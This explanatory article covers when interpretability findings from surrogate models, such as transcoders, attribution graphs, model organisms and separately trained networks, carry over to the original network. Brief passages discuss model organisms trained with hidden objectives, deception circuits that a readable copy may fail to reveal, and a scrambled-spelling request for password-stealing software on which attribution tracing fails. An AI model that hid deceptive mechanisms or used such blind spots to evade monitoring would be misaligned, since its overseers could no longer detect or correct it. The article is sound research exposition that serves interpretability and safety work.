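# When findings on surrogate or replacement models transfer to the original network

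## What surrogate models are and what it means for a finding to transfer

A surrogate model is a model that researchers study in place of another, the target, to learn about the target. Surrogates are common in research on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights set by training. They are especially common in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network computes internally and how that produces its outputs. A finding about the surrogate transfers when it is also true of the target. Whether it does depends on how the surrogate came about and on what exactly researchers claim to have found.

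Researchers use surrogates because the target is often hard to study directly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability tools need a model's full internals, while the interfaces to most widely used language models return, at best, probabilities for a few likely next words. Its comparison of eleven models had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which return no probabilities. Few groups can also afford to train a large model again just to see what changes. Sometimes researchers have all of the target's weights but cannot make sense of them, so they build a more readable copy. Some traits that worry safety researchers, such as a hidden objective, may not exist in any available model, so researchers deliberately train a model to have them.

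### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. A transformer processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), language models long miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters. The model gives each token an embedding, a list of hundreds to thousands of numbers, and all later computation works on such lists.

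The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream ("reads") and adds its output back in ("writes"), so that after n layers the stream holds a plain sum:

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

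Here h₀ is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one component contributed to the result, or remove that component's term and see what happens. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's stream to another's. A head's attention pattern determines which earlier tokens it reads from and how heavily, and a separate set of weights determines what it copies from them. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token's stream separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the values of a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers. It then applies a nonlinear function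 such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size. Roughly, MLP layers transform the information that attention moves between positions, and they often supply stored facts.

Reading such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why a network might do this. Suppose a single number h = f₁ − f₂ carries two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). A value of 1 then means that only the first feature is present, and −1 that only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present,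 because they cancel to 0, the same value as when both are absent. If each feature occurs independently in one input in a hundred, this happens about once in ten thousand inputs, so one number can store two features with few errors. But that number then responds to two unrelated things. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

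So researchers look for better units than neurons. From here on, a feature means a unit or direction inside a model that is active for a recognisable kind of input. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons or stream values. One much-studied example is a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request. Finding this direction does not show that the model represents refusal only in this way. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as heads, layers or features, that together produce a behaviour. To test whether a feature or circuit does what it seems to do, researchers apply a perturbation, a deliberate change to an internal activation, and see what it affects. An ablation sets a component to zero or to some baseline value.

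### How a surrogate is tied to its target

The oldest kind of surrogate is fitted to the target's outputs. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe how to generate inputs, record the target's output for each, and fit a decision tree or a linear model to those pairs. The measure of success is how closely the surrogate matches the target, so one that repeats all of the target's mistakes scores perfectly. A simple model can rarely match a complex one on every input, so many methods fit the surrogate only in a neighbourhood around one case. The choice of neighbourhood can change the explanation. When Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to a neural network around a single point, the weight on one of the two input variables was positive for the widest neighbourhood and negative for narrower ones. In distillation, a student network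 also learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, but the student may be no easier to interpret because it is a neural network too.

Fitting a surrogate to the target's internal activations, layer by layer, ties it more closely to the target. The main tool is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active layer trained to predict the output of one MLP layer from that layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) did this for language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using transcoders whose features can also write to later layers. Swapping the target's MLP layers for transcoders gives a replacement model, which keeps the target's attention heads. An explanation obtained this way is primarily an explanation of the replacement model, and it holds for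 the original only if the replacement is faithful (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

Model organisms take their name from biology, where researchers study a fly or a mouse to learn about other animals. Here the surrogate is a copy of a base model, trained further to have an unwanted or unusual trait. The copy inherits most of what the base model learned. *How to train your model organism* (2026) asks that an organism reliably show the intended behaviour and remain about as capable as the kind of model one wants to interpret, because a damaged model is poor evidence about a capable one.

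Model organisms have a complication that other surrogates mostly lack. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model from replacing the treatment. When the model is replaced, the main worry is whether the result generalises to the target. When the treatment is replaced, such as by using a short round of extra training instead of training from scratch, the worry is whether the experiment measures the right thing at all. Such substitutes tend to overstate how vulnerable a model is to privacy attacks, for instance. A model organism seems to involve both kinds of replacement, since it stands in for a model that nobody has, and a brief, deliberate training run stands in for whatever would normally have produced the trait.

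The surrogate and the original are least closely related when they were trained separately. The surrogate may be a small model, an open model from another company, or the same architecture trained again from a different random seed (the random numbers that set the starting weights). Neither network starts from the other's weights or is fitted to the other. For example, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, hoping to learn about models like GPT-3, which has 96 layers. The justification for applying findings from one network to the other has to come from universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits.

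A surrogate can belong to more than one of these kinds. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) made 96 of its model organisms by distillation, so each was both an organism and a student.

### Four claims that may or may not carry over

Suppose a team studies a surrogate and reports that it refuses dangerous requests, that it has an internal direction for danger, that three attention heads and an MLP layer use this direction to produce the refusal, and that a monitor based on the direction detects dangerous requests. Each of these findings could be true of the target without the others.

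The existence of a behaviour is usually the easiest claim to check, since one can run the target and look. A surrogate helps mainly by suggesting where to look. For model organisms, however, this claim transfers least, because the researchers put the behaviour there. Its presence shows that a model can have the behaviour but is not evidence about whether the target does.

To say that a model represents a concept is to make a claim about its activations. The standard evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present in the input. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the step from "decodable" to "the model computes with it" among the field's common gaps between evidence and claim. This gap exists even when the original model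 is studied directly, and using a surrogate adds a second gap because the finding must also transfer to the original.

Saying that a particular circuit produces the behaviour is a stronger claim, and it needs evidence from perturbations. Even within a single model, showing that a pathway is enough to produce a behaviour does not show that the model depends on that pathway, because another may produce the same behaviour. Two networks could both contain the circuit but rely on it to quite different degrees.

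A detection method will work on the target network only if the trait leaves the kind of trace there that the method picks up. Either this claim or the claim about circuits can hold without the other. A monitor might work in two networks that compute the danger direction through different circuits. Or it might do well on a model organism only because the training that installed the trait left an unusually obvious trace. Szablewski and colleagues found that how easily interpretability methods expose an organism's hidden behaviour depends strongly on how the organism was made, so they doubt that current organisms are valid stand-ins for testing such methods.

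Safety arguments rely on claims that a network lacks some mechanism. Barez and colleagues note that if researchers search a readable copy for a deception circuit and find none, they have learned only that they could not find one in the copy. The target may produce the same outputs by other means.

### Same answer, different steps

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points to sorting algorithms as a familiar example of different methods producing the same result. Suppose a target uses selection sort, which finds the smallest number in a list, swaps it to the front, and repeats this on the rest. Its surrogate uses merge sort, which orders the numbers within pairs, then combines the pairs by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both turn 3, 4, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list too. Someone who studied only the surrogate could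 correctly conclude that the target sorts lists, but would be wrong to conclude that it does so by merging pairs, and testing both on more lists would not reveal the error.

Perturbing the two programs exposes the difference between them. If we pause both after their first step, the target's memory holds 1, 4, 3, 2, and the surrogate's holds 3, 4, 1, 2, since both pairs were already in order. If we then swap the first two numbers in each memory and let the programs finish, the target returns 4, 1, 2, 3 and the surrogate returns 1, 2, 4, 3.

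Behavioural agreement is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's on a given set of inputs. It is perfect in the sorting example. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the surrogate computes its outputs by the same internal steps as the target. We test it by checking whether both respond alike to the same perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues use the term this way, and they acknowledge that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the underlying model.

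Other definitions are similar to this one but not identical. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the model's own at each layer, which can be tested without perturbing anything. Shi and colleagues set a stricter requirement for mechanistic faithfulness, the top level of their six-level scale of claims about features. The account must predict the results of interventions that nobody used to fit it. Two levels lower, they place functional substitution, where swapping in a reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour intact. They state that a substitute can pass that test without reproducing the original computation.

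Agreement and faithfulness are both matters of degree, and measurements of either hold only for the inputs and perturbations tested. Measuring agreement requires only the ability to query the target model, while testing faithfulness requires access to its activations. With a closed model, the closest alternative is to change the input. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from a prompt and recorded how much the model's answer changed. This shows which parts of the text the answer depends on, but not how the model gets from the text to the answer.

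## The view that a close copy, checked against the original, can be trusted

Researchers who work with readable copies of a network know that a copy differs from the original. They argue that a finding from the copy can still be trusted if the copy closely matches the original and the finding passes a test on the original itself. In the 1990s, researchers checked the match by comparing only the final outputs, but they now compare every layer.

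### Matching the answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. Ordinary tree-building algorithms learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, and each question divides these further, so few are left near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN avoids this shortage by using the network as an oracle to label new cases. Before it chooses a question, it generates cases that fit all the earlier answers on that branch until it has at least 1,000 labelled cases. It extends the tree at the point where agreement with the network could increase most. It estimates this potential gain by multiplying the share of cases that reach the point by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.

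Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network agree. On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and recognizing protein-coding DNA, trees limited to 15 questions reached fidelities of 85.7% to 95.9%. They also classified more accurately than trees learned directly from the data, so the queries evidently gave them something the network had learned. But fidelity and accuracy can differ. On a task about promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts), the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. The published percentages imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in about 6% of cases, each of which lowered the tree's fidelity.

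LIME, a method from 2016, gives up on covering every input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, so they explain one prediction at a time. For a piece of text, LIME deletes random sets of words, records the target's output for each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

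L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the target and x is the input being explained. L is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, summed over the altered versions of x, with πₓ giving more weight to versions closer to x. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of words the explanation may use. Poyiadzi and colleagues show that narrowing the range of inputs makes it easier for a surrogate to be both simple and accurate. The modern methods described below also accept a narrower range in exchange for simplicity and accuracy.

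Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME where they already knew the right answer. They trained product-review classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training images had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. These results are good evidence that LIME can identify which parts of the input matter, but they don't show whether it can explain how the classifier gets from snow to "wolf".

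### False in detail, but still useful

A small decision tree or a linear model doesn't work the way a neural network does. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations based on such models "must be wrong" and that we should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this kind of complaint the rationalization objection. In Fleisher's reconstruction, the explaining model computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different answers. A model with both defects probably provides no significant understanding of the network, so these explanations provide none.

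Fleisher accepts that the models have both defects. A simple model that agreed with the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary, so some disagreement is unavoidable. But Fleisher argues that the defects don't rule out understanding, because scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, belongs to a model in which gas molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, yet the law is roughly right under conditions that physicists know well, and students who learn it come to understand something about gases. A more accurate equation exists, but it is harder to use. Another model explains why vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to others that failed to find a meal. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Those assumptions remove everything except the pattern of interest, which is that bats who return favours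 do better in the long run.

Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. According to Fleisher, a useful idealisation makes a model simple enough to grasp, shows which factors make no causal difference, and directs attention to one causal pattern among many. A LIME model can do all three for a network.

But some distortions are just errors. *SIDEs* cites a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This shortcut overstated the farms' share of the pollution and understated the highways' share, and it was later dropped. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but the difference seems to be that the nitrogen model was wrong about the very question people wanted to use it to answer.

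By that standard, LIME's linear form is harmless if we want to know which words swayed a prediction, but it is a serious fault if we want to know how the network computes, because the linear model gets the steps wrong. So the idealisation defence doesn't extend to claims about circuits without further work to show that the surrogate is at least roughly right about those steps.

### Copying the layers

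The modern approach begins with a single MLP layer. The transcoder in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* takes the layer's input x and computes

z = ReLU(E x + b)

TC(x) = D z + c

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in the matrix E, its encoder vector, determines which inputs activate it. Its column in D, its decoder vector, is what it adds to the output when active. The numbers in b and c are constants learned in training. There are far more features than the input has dimensions, and training minimises

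‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared gap between the transcoder's output and the real layer's. The second is the sum of all feature activations, so it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse match.

This design makes connections between features easy to read. Suppose one feature writes to the residual stream and a feature in a later layer reads from it. Because the stream is a sum, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is

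(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed number computed from the weights, so it describes the connection for all inputs. The same method works for input tokens. For one feature in GPT2-small, a 12-layer model, the tokens with the strongest direct effect included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

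To see how far such reading can go, the researchers picked features at random and tried to work out what activated them without looking at any text. For one feature, they traced contributions from a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most confirmed the guess. This is a fair test of whether people can read the transcoder, but it doesn't show whether the target uses a similar feature.

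Ameisen and colleagues extended the design to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the target's residual stream at layer ℓ, the features at that layer and the reconstruction of its MLP output are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. D(1→ℓ) holds what features in layer 1 write to layer ℓ, and so on. Training fits all layers at once by minimising a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty:

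Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers, and y(ℓ) is the target's true MLP output. The second runs over features, where aᵢ is a feature's activation, dᵢ is all its decoder vectors joined into one, and c is a constant. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features, and a feature that is clearly on can grow stronger without adding much to the penalty.

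Letting features write across layers is useful because many networks seem to amplify the same information in layer after layer. Separate transcoders represent this as a long chain of near-identical features. A cross-layer feature can replace the chain, which shortens explanations but merges steps that the target may take separately. The method takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. For an open model with 9 billion parameters, they estimate that 5 million features would take roughly 3,800 hours on a single H100 data-centre chip.

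### Correcting the copy for one prompt

Small errors accumulate in a replacement model because earlier reconstructions alter the input to each later layer, and the transcoder was not trained on such altered input. Even the best replacement for an 18-layer research model matched the original's next-token prediction on only about half of the test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which holds for one prompt. They run the target on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the stream before each layer, and freeze both at those values. For every layer and token, they then add an error term, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer* as the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. If the MLP wrote 5.0 in some direction and the transcoder wrote 4.6, the error term in that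 direction is a constant 0.4.

The correction makes all activations and outputs equal the target's exactly, so their agreement isn't evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The corrected model describes the target's run on this prompt in units that people can interpret, with the unexplained part labeled separately.

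An attribution graph is a map of that description. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. To get w, take each decoder vector that s writes before t reads, follow it through the network to t's position, and compute its dot product with t's encoder vector. The "following" uses a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a slight change in each input. Here it covers only routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The MLP outputs stay fixed, because the features have taken over their role.

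Everything between two features is now linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its total input. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.0 receives 1.2 from one feature, −0.3 from another and 0.4 from an error term. The total is 1.3, so the feature is active. Without the first source, the total would be 0.1 and the feature would be inactive. An edge is therefore a prediction about what happens to a feature when the edge's source changes.

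Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues delete the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes".

### An acronym, from graph to test

In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to be recalling its name.

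In the graph, three main paths lead to the answer, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word feed into others that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" for "Digital" and "say _A" for "Analytics". These feed into combined features, such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score for the output. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. The supernode for "Digital" contains three features that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Their differences don't matter for this prompt because all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

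So far this is a finding about the surrogate. To test it in the target, the researchers reversed the sign of every feature in one supernode at a time. They calculated the MLP outputs that this change would produce over a chosen range of layers, forced the outputs to those values, and let the rest of the target run. Attention patterns stayed at their original values here too. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial, as the graph predicted. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected the "say DA_" features.

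The confirmation has weaknesses, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to match the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights. The test is more informative further along, where a change to "Analytics" passes through intermediate features to the answer. For each test, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. Suppressing "say _A" at the standard strength barely affected the answer, and an effect appeared only when they set it to minus five times its original value. They attribute this to the supernode's size, since it contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. That is plausible, but such a strong intervention shows only that a path exists in the target, not how much the target normally relies on it.

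### Why match every layer

In the sorting example from the previous section, two programs returned the same lists by different methods. A surrogate that only has to match the final list could use either method. If it must also match the target's memory after every step, merge sort fails as a copy of selection sort, because their memories differ after the first step.

The strongest reason to trust a transcoder more than a LIME model is that it is checked against the network's internal states. A surrogate fitted only to a network's outputs can compute them in any way. One fitted to 18 layers has to reproduce nearly the same internal state at each layer, so its mechanism can differ from the network's only between one layer and the next. It also has to do this across a wide variety of text, which makes a shortcut less likely to work. Ameisen and colleagues give both reasons, but only as grounds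 for hope. They state that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and fail on unusual inputs. Cross-layer features weaken the argument further, because a feature that reads at layer 3 and writes at layer 10 spans several layers over which its mechanism can differ from the network's.

Since close matching can't guarantee the right mechanism, findings from the surrogate have to be tested on the original network. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses, which interventions then confirm or refine. They compare the method to observation in biology. The mechanisms inside a model are often hard to guess in advance, and a graph can suggest candidates that nobody would have thought to test. On this view an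 imperfect surrogate is acceptable, because a wrong hypothesis wastes some effort and then fails its test. This protects against false claims that someone has tested, but much less against missing the mechanisms that the surrogate leaves out, since those never become hypotheses.

Other groups can now run both stages with an open-source library from Hanna and colleagues, which builds the graphs and performs the interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers found that when Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, is given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it first activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that the graph also contains shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. Someone who saw only the model's answer could easily have missed either route.

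### What the graphs leave out

Because the method freezes attention patterns, it can trace what information moved between tokens but not why it moved, which is sometimes all that needs explaining. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", models complete it with "Sally" using induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Similarly, when the model correctly chose option B in a question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking B as correct but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. In the acronym example, the word "National" seems to have almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly contributes to the attention patterns.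 They call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. Researchers have since proposed an extension that covers attention.

Error terms hide things in a different way. They feed into later nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders tend to reconstruct poorly on prompts like this one that are unlike ordinary text. This is a problem for safety work, which often focuses on unusual prompts.

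The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can be important. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. Explaining why Haiku confidently makes something up requires explaining why the features for declining stayed off, but a graph of active features doesn't include them.

People can also misread features that the transcoder has captured. Addition is unusually easy to check, because researchers can run every two-digit problem and see when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues first labelled such features from examples of text, they made many mistakes. For example, they labelled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect the problem to be worse for vaguer concepts such as refusal.

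Attribution graphs break addition down into many features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of digits. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" such shapes because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. A transcoder could then match the original model on many sums and still give a misleading picture of how that model represents numbers.

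## The view that separately trained networks learn the same mechanisms

A transcoder has to match the target layer by layer, which takes the target's weights and a lot of computing power. Many researchers instead study a small or open model trained separately from the target. They reason that networks which learn similar tasks from similar data develop similar internals, so a mechanism found in a model they can inspect should also exist in one they can't.

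### From convergent learning to universality

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random seeds. They wanted to know whether the networks had learned the same features or had reached nearly equal accuracy with different ones. They couldn't match neurons by position, because shuffling a layer's neurons along with their connections leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Instead, they paired neurons whose activations rose and fell together. Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts in the other network, while others had none.

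In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the general form of the universality hypothesis, which is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called the hypothesis speculative and their evidence anecdotal. The evidence was mainly that they kept finding two kinds of feature in different vision models. One kind detects curves, and the other detects places where fine detail meets a smooth area, such as the edge of an object against a blurred background.

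They also explained why correlated neurons aren't enough to show that two networks have learned the same feature. A fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs even though they detect different things. To show that a circuit is universal, researchers would have to identify the same features across several layers of several models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

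Olah and colleagues argue that if every species had cells with completely different parts, studying cells in general would make little sense, and biologists might concentrate on a few important species. Likewise, if universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers should concentrate on a few models that matter to society. If it is true in the strongest sense, they could compile a "periodic table" of features that holds for every model. Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases, where only some lessons transfer between models.

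### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Addition on a clock with 113 hours shows the difference. A network can add a and b on this clock by turning each number into a rotation, combining the two rotations, and giving every possible answer c the score

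2 cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is highest when c is the right answer. This works for any whole number k from 1 to 56, so there are 56 possible circuits. A network can use several at once and add up their scores. Suppose one network uses k = 4 and another uses k = 17. Deleting everything related to k = 4 would ruin the first network's performance without affecting the second's. This pair fits weak universality, since both networks add by rotating, but not strong universality.

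If strong universality holds, a researcher could learn the target's circuit by studying the surrogate, but under weak universality they would get only a list of candidates. Checking the target for 56 known possibilities is still much easier than starting from nothing. However, the check requires the target's activations, so nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can run it on that model.

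### Why networks might converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest argument for convergence. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the world outside. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same events.

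One reason to expect convergence is that each task a model must perform rules out some ways of representing the data, so fewer remain for a model that performs many tasks. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins had earlier called the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions the contravariance principle. Huh and colleagues add that if a best representation exists, large models are more likely to reach it, while small ones may arrive at different compromises. A larger model also has more ways to fit the same data, which could work against convergence. Huh and colleagues expect this to be countered by simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to find simple fits, which they think grows stronger with size.

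These reasons support inferences from one large, capable model to another much more strongly than inferences from a two-layer transformer to GPT-3. If anything, the argument from size implies that small models will differ from large models and from each other.

Shared data provides another reason, which Huh and colleagues work out for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. If f(x) is the list of numbers that represents observation x, the ideal network of this kind satisfies

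f(x₁) · f(x₂) = log [ P(x₁, x₂) / (P(x₁) P(x₂)) ] + constant

The fraction measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If waves and gulls each appear in 1% of observations and appear together in 0.5%, the fraction is 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 50. If every event produces one image and one sentence, and no two events share an image or a sentence, then the fraction for any two images equals the fraction for the two corresponding sentences. A vision model and a language model should therefore arrive at the same table of similarities.

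Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information. For example, a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and text can't fully convey a solar eclipse. They also expect less convergence among systems built for one narrow purpose. Some of the convergence so far may come from AI researchers' shared tastes and hardware, in which case it could end when those change. Huh and colleagues leave open how to interpret their own measurements, in which alignment between language and vision models rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

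Philosophical critics have mostly attacked the claimed link between representations and reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but objects that they could not converge to the supposed endpoint, a set of statistics about events, because it is not itself a representation. This objection matters little for surrogates, because a researcher needs two networks to resemble each other, whether or not they resemble reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more relevant worry by suggesting that some of the measured alignment may reflect chance correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but points out that measured alignment depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the models. Two models whose representations align on Wikipedia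 captions may not align on the unusual prompts that concern safety researchers.

### Alike in representation, different in computation

Huh and colleagues define convergence in terms of kernels. A network's kernel is a table of how similar its representations of each pair of inputs are, calculated as the dot product f(x₁) · f(x₂). It doesn't describe how the network computes those representations or what it does with them.

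Suppose two networks have identical hidden layers with two neurons, h₁ and h₂. One network outputs h₁ + h₂ and the other outputs h₁ − h₂. Their kernels are the same, but when the hidden layer holds 3 and 1, they answer 4 and 2. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove for two-layer linear networks that representation and function can come apart in either direction. Such a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden layer, then by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

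W₂ W₁ x = (W₂ Q⁻¹)(Q W₁) x

so the hidden layer can change enormously while the output stays the same. To illustrate this freedom, they chose weights that solve a classification task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

Two networks with the same outputs and the same kernel at one layer may still have reached that layer by different steps, as the two sorting programs did with the same final list. Yet according to *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, research on differences between models has mostly examined single layers, and representations rather than circuits.

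Similar representations do support some inferences. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two representations are similar under its definition, any information that can be read out of one can also be read out of the other. So if a probe detects danger in the surrogate's activations, a suitable probe should also detect it in the target's, though that wouldn't show that the target uses the information.

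### Could a hard enough task force the same circuits?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue mathematically that similar representations can force a closer match. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map (plus a constant) translates one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual neurons match one to one, apart from scaling.

Suppose two neurons in network A receive the values u and v, and two neurons in network B receive u + v and u − v. A linear map translates between them, so the networks are weakly aligned here, although no single neurons match. Then each neuron applies ReLU, whose cutoff at zero puts a bend in A's outputs where u = 0 and where v = 0, but B's outputs bend where u + v = 0 and where u − v = 0. A linear map can't move a bend, so the alignment is lost at the next layer if that layer uses these neurons. Networks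 that are weakly aligned at both layers must therefore have matching neurons at the first. In general,

share of matched neurons ≥ m / d

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number that the task forces the layer to use. If a task requires 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 60% of them must match.

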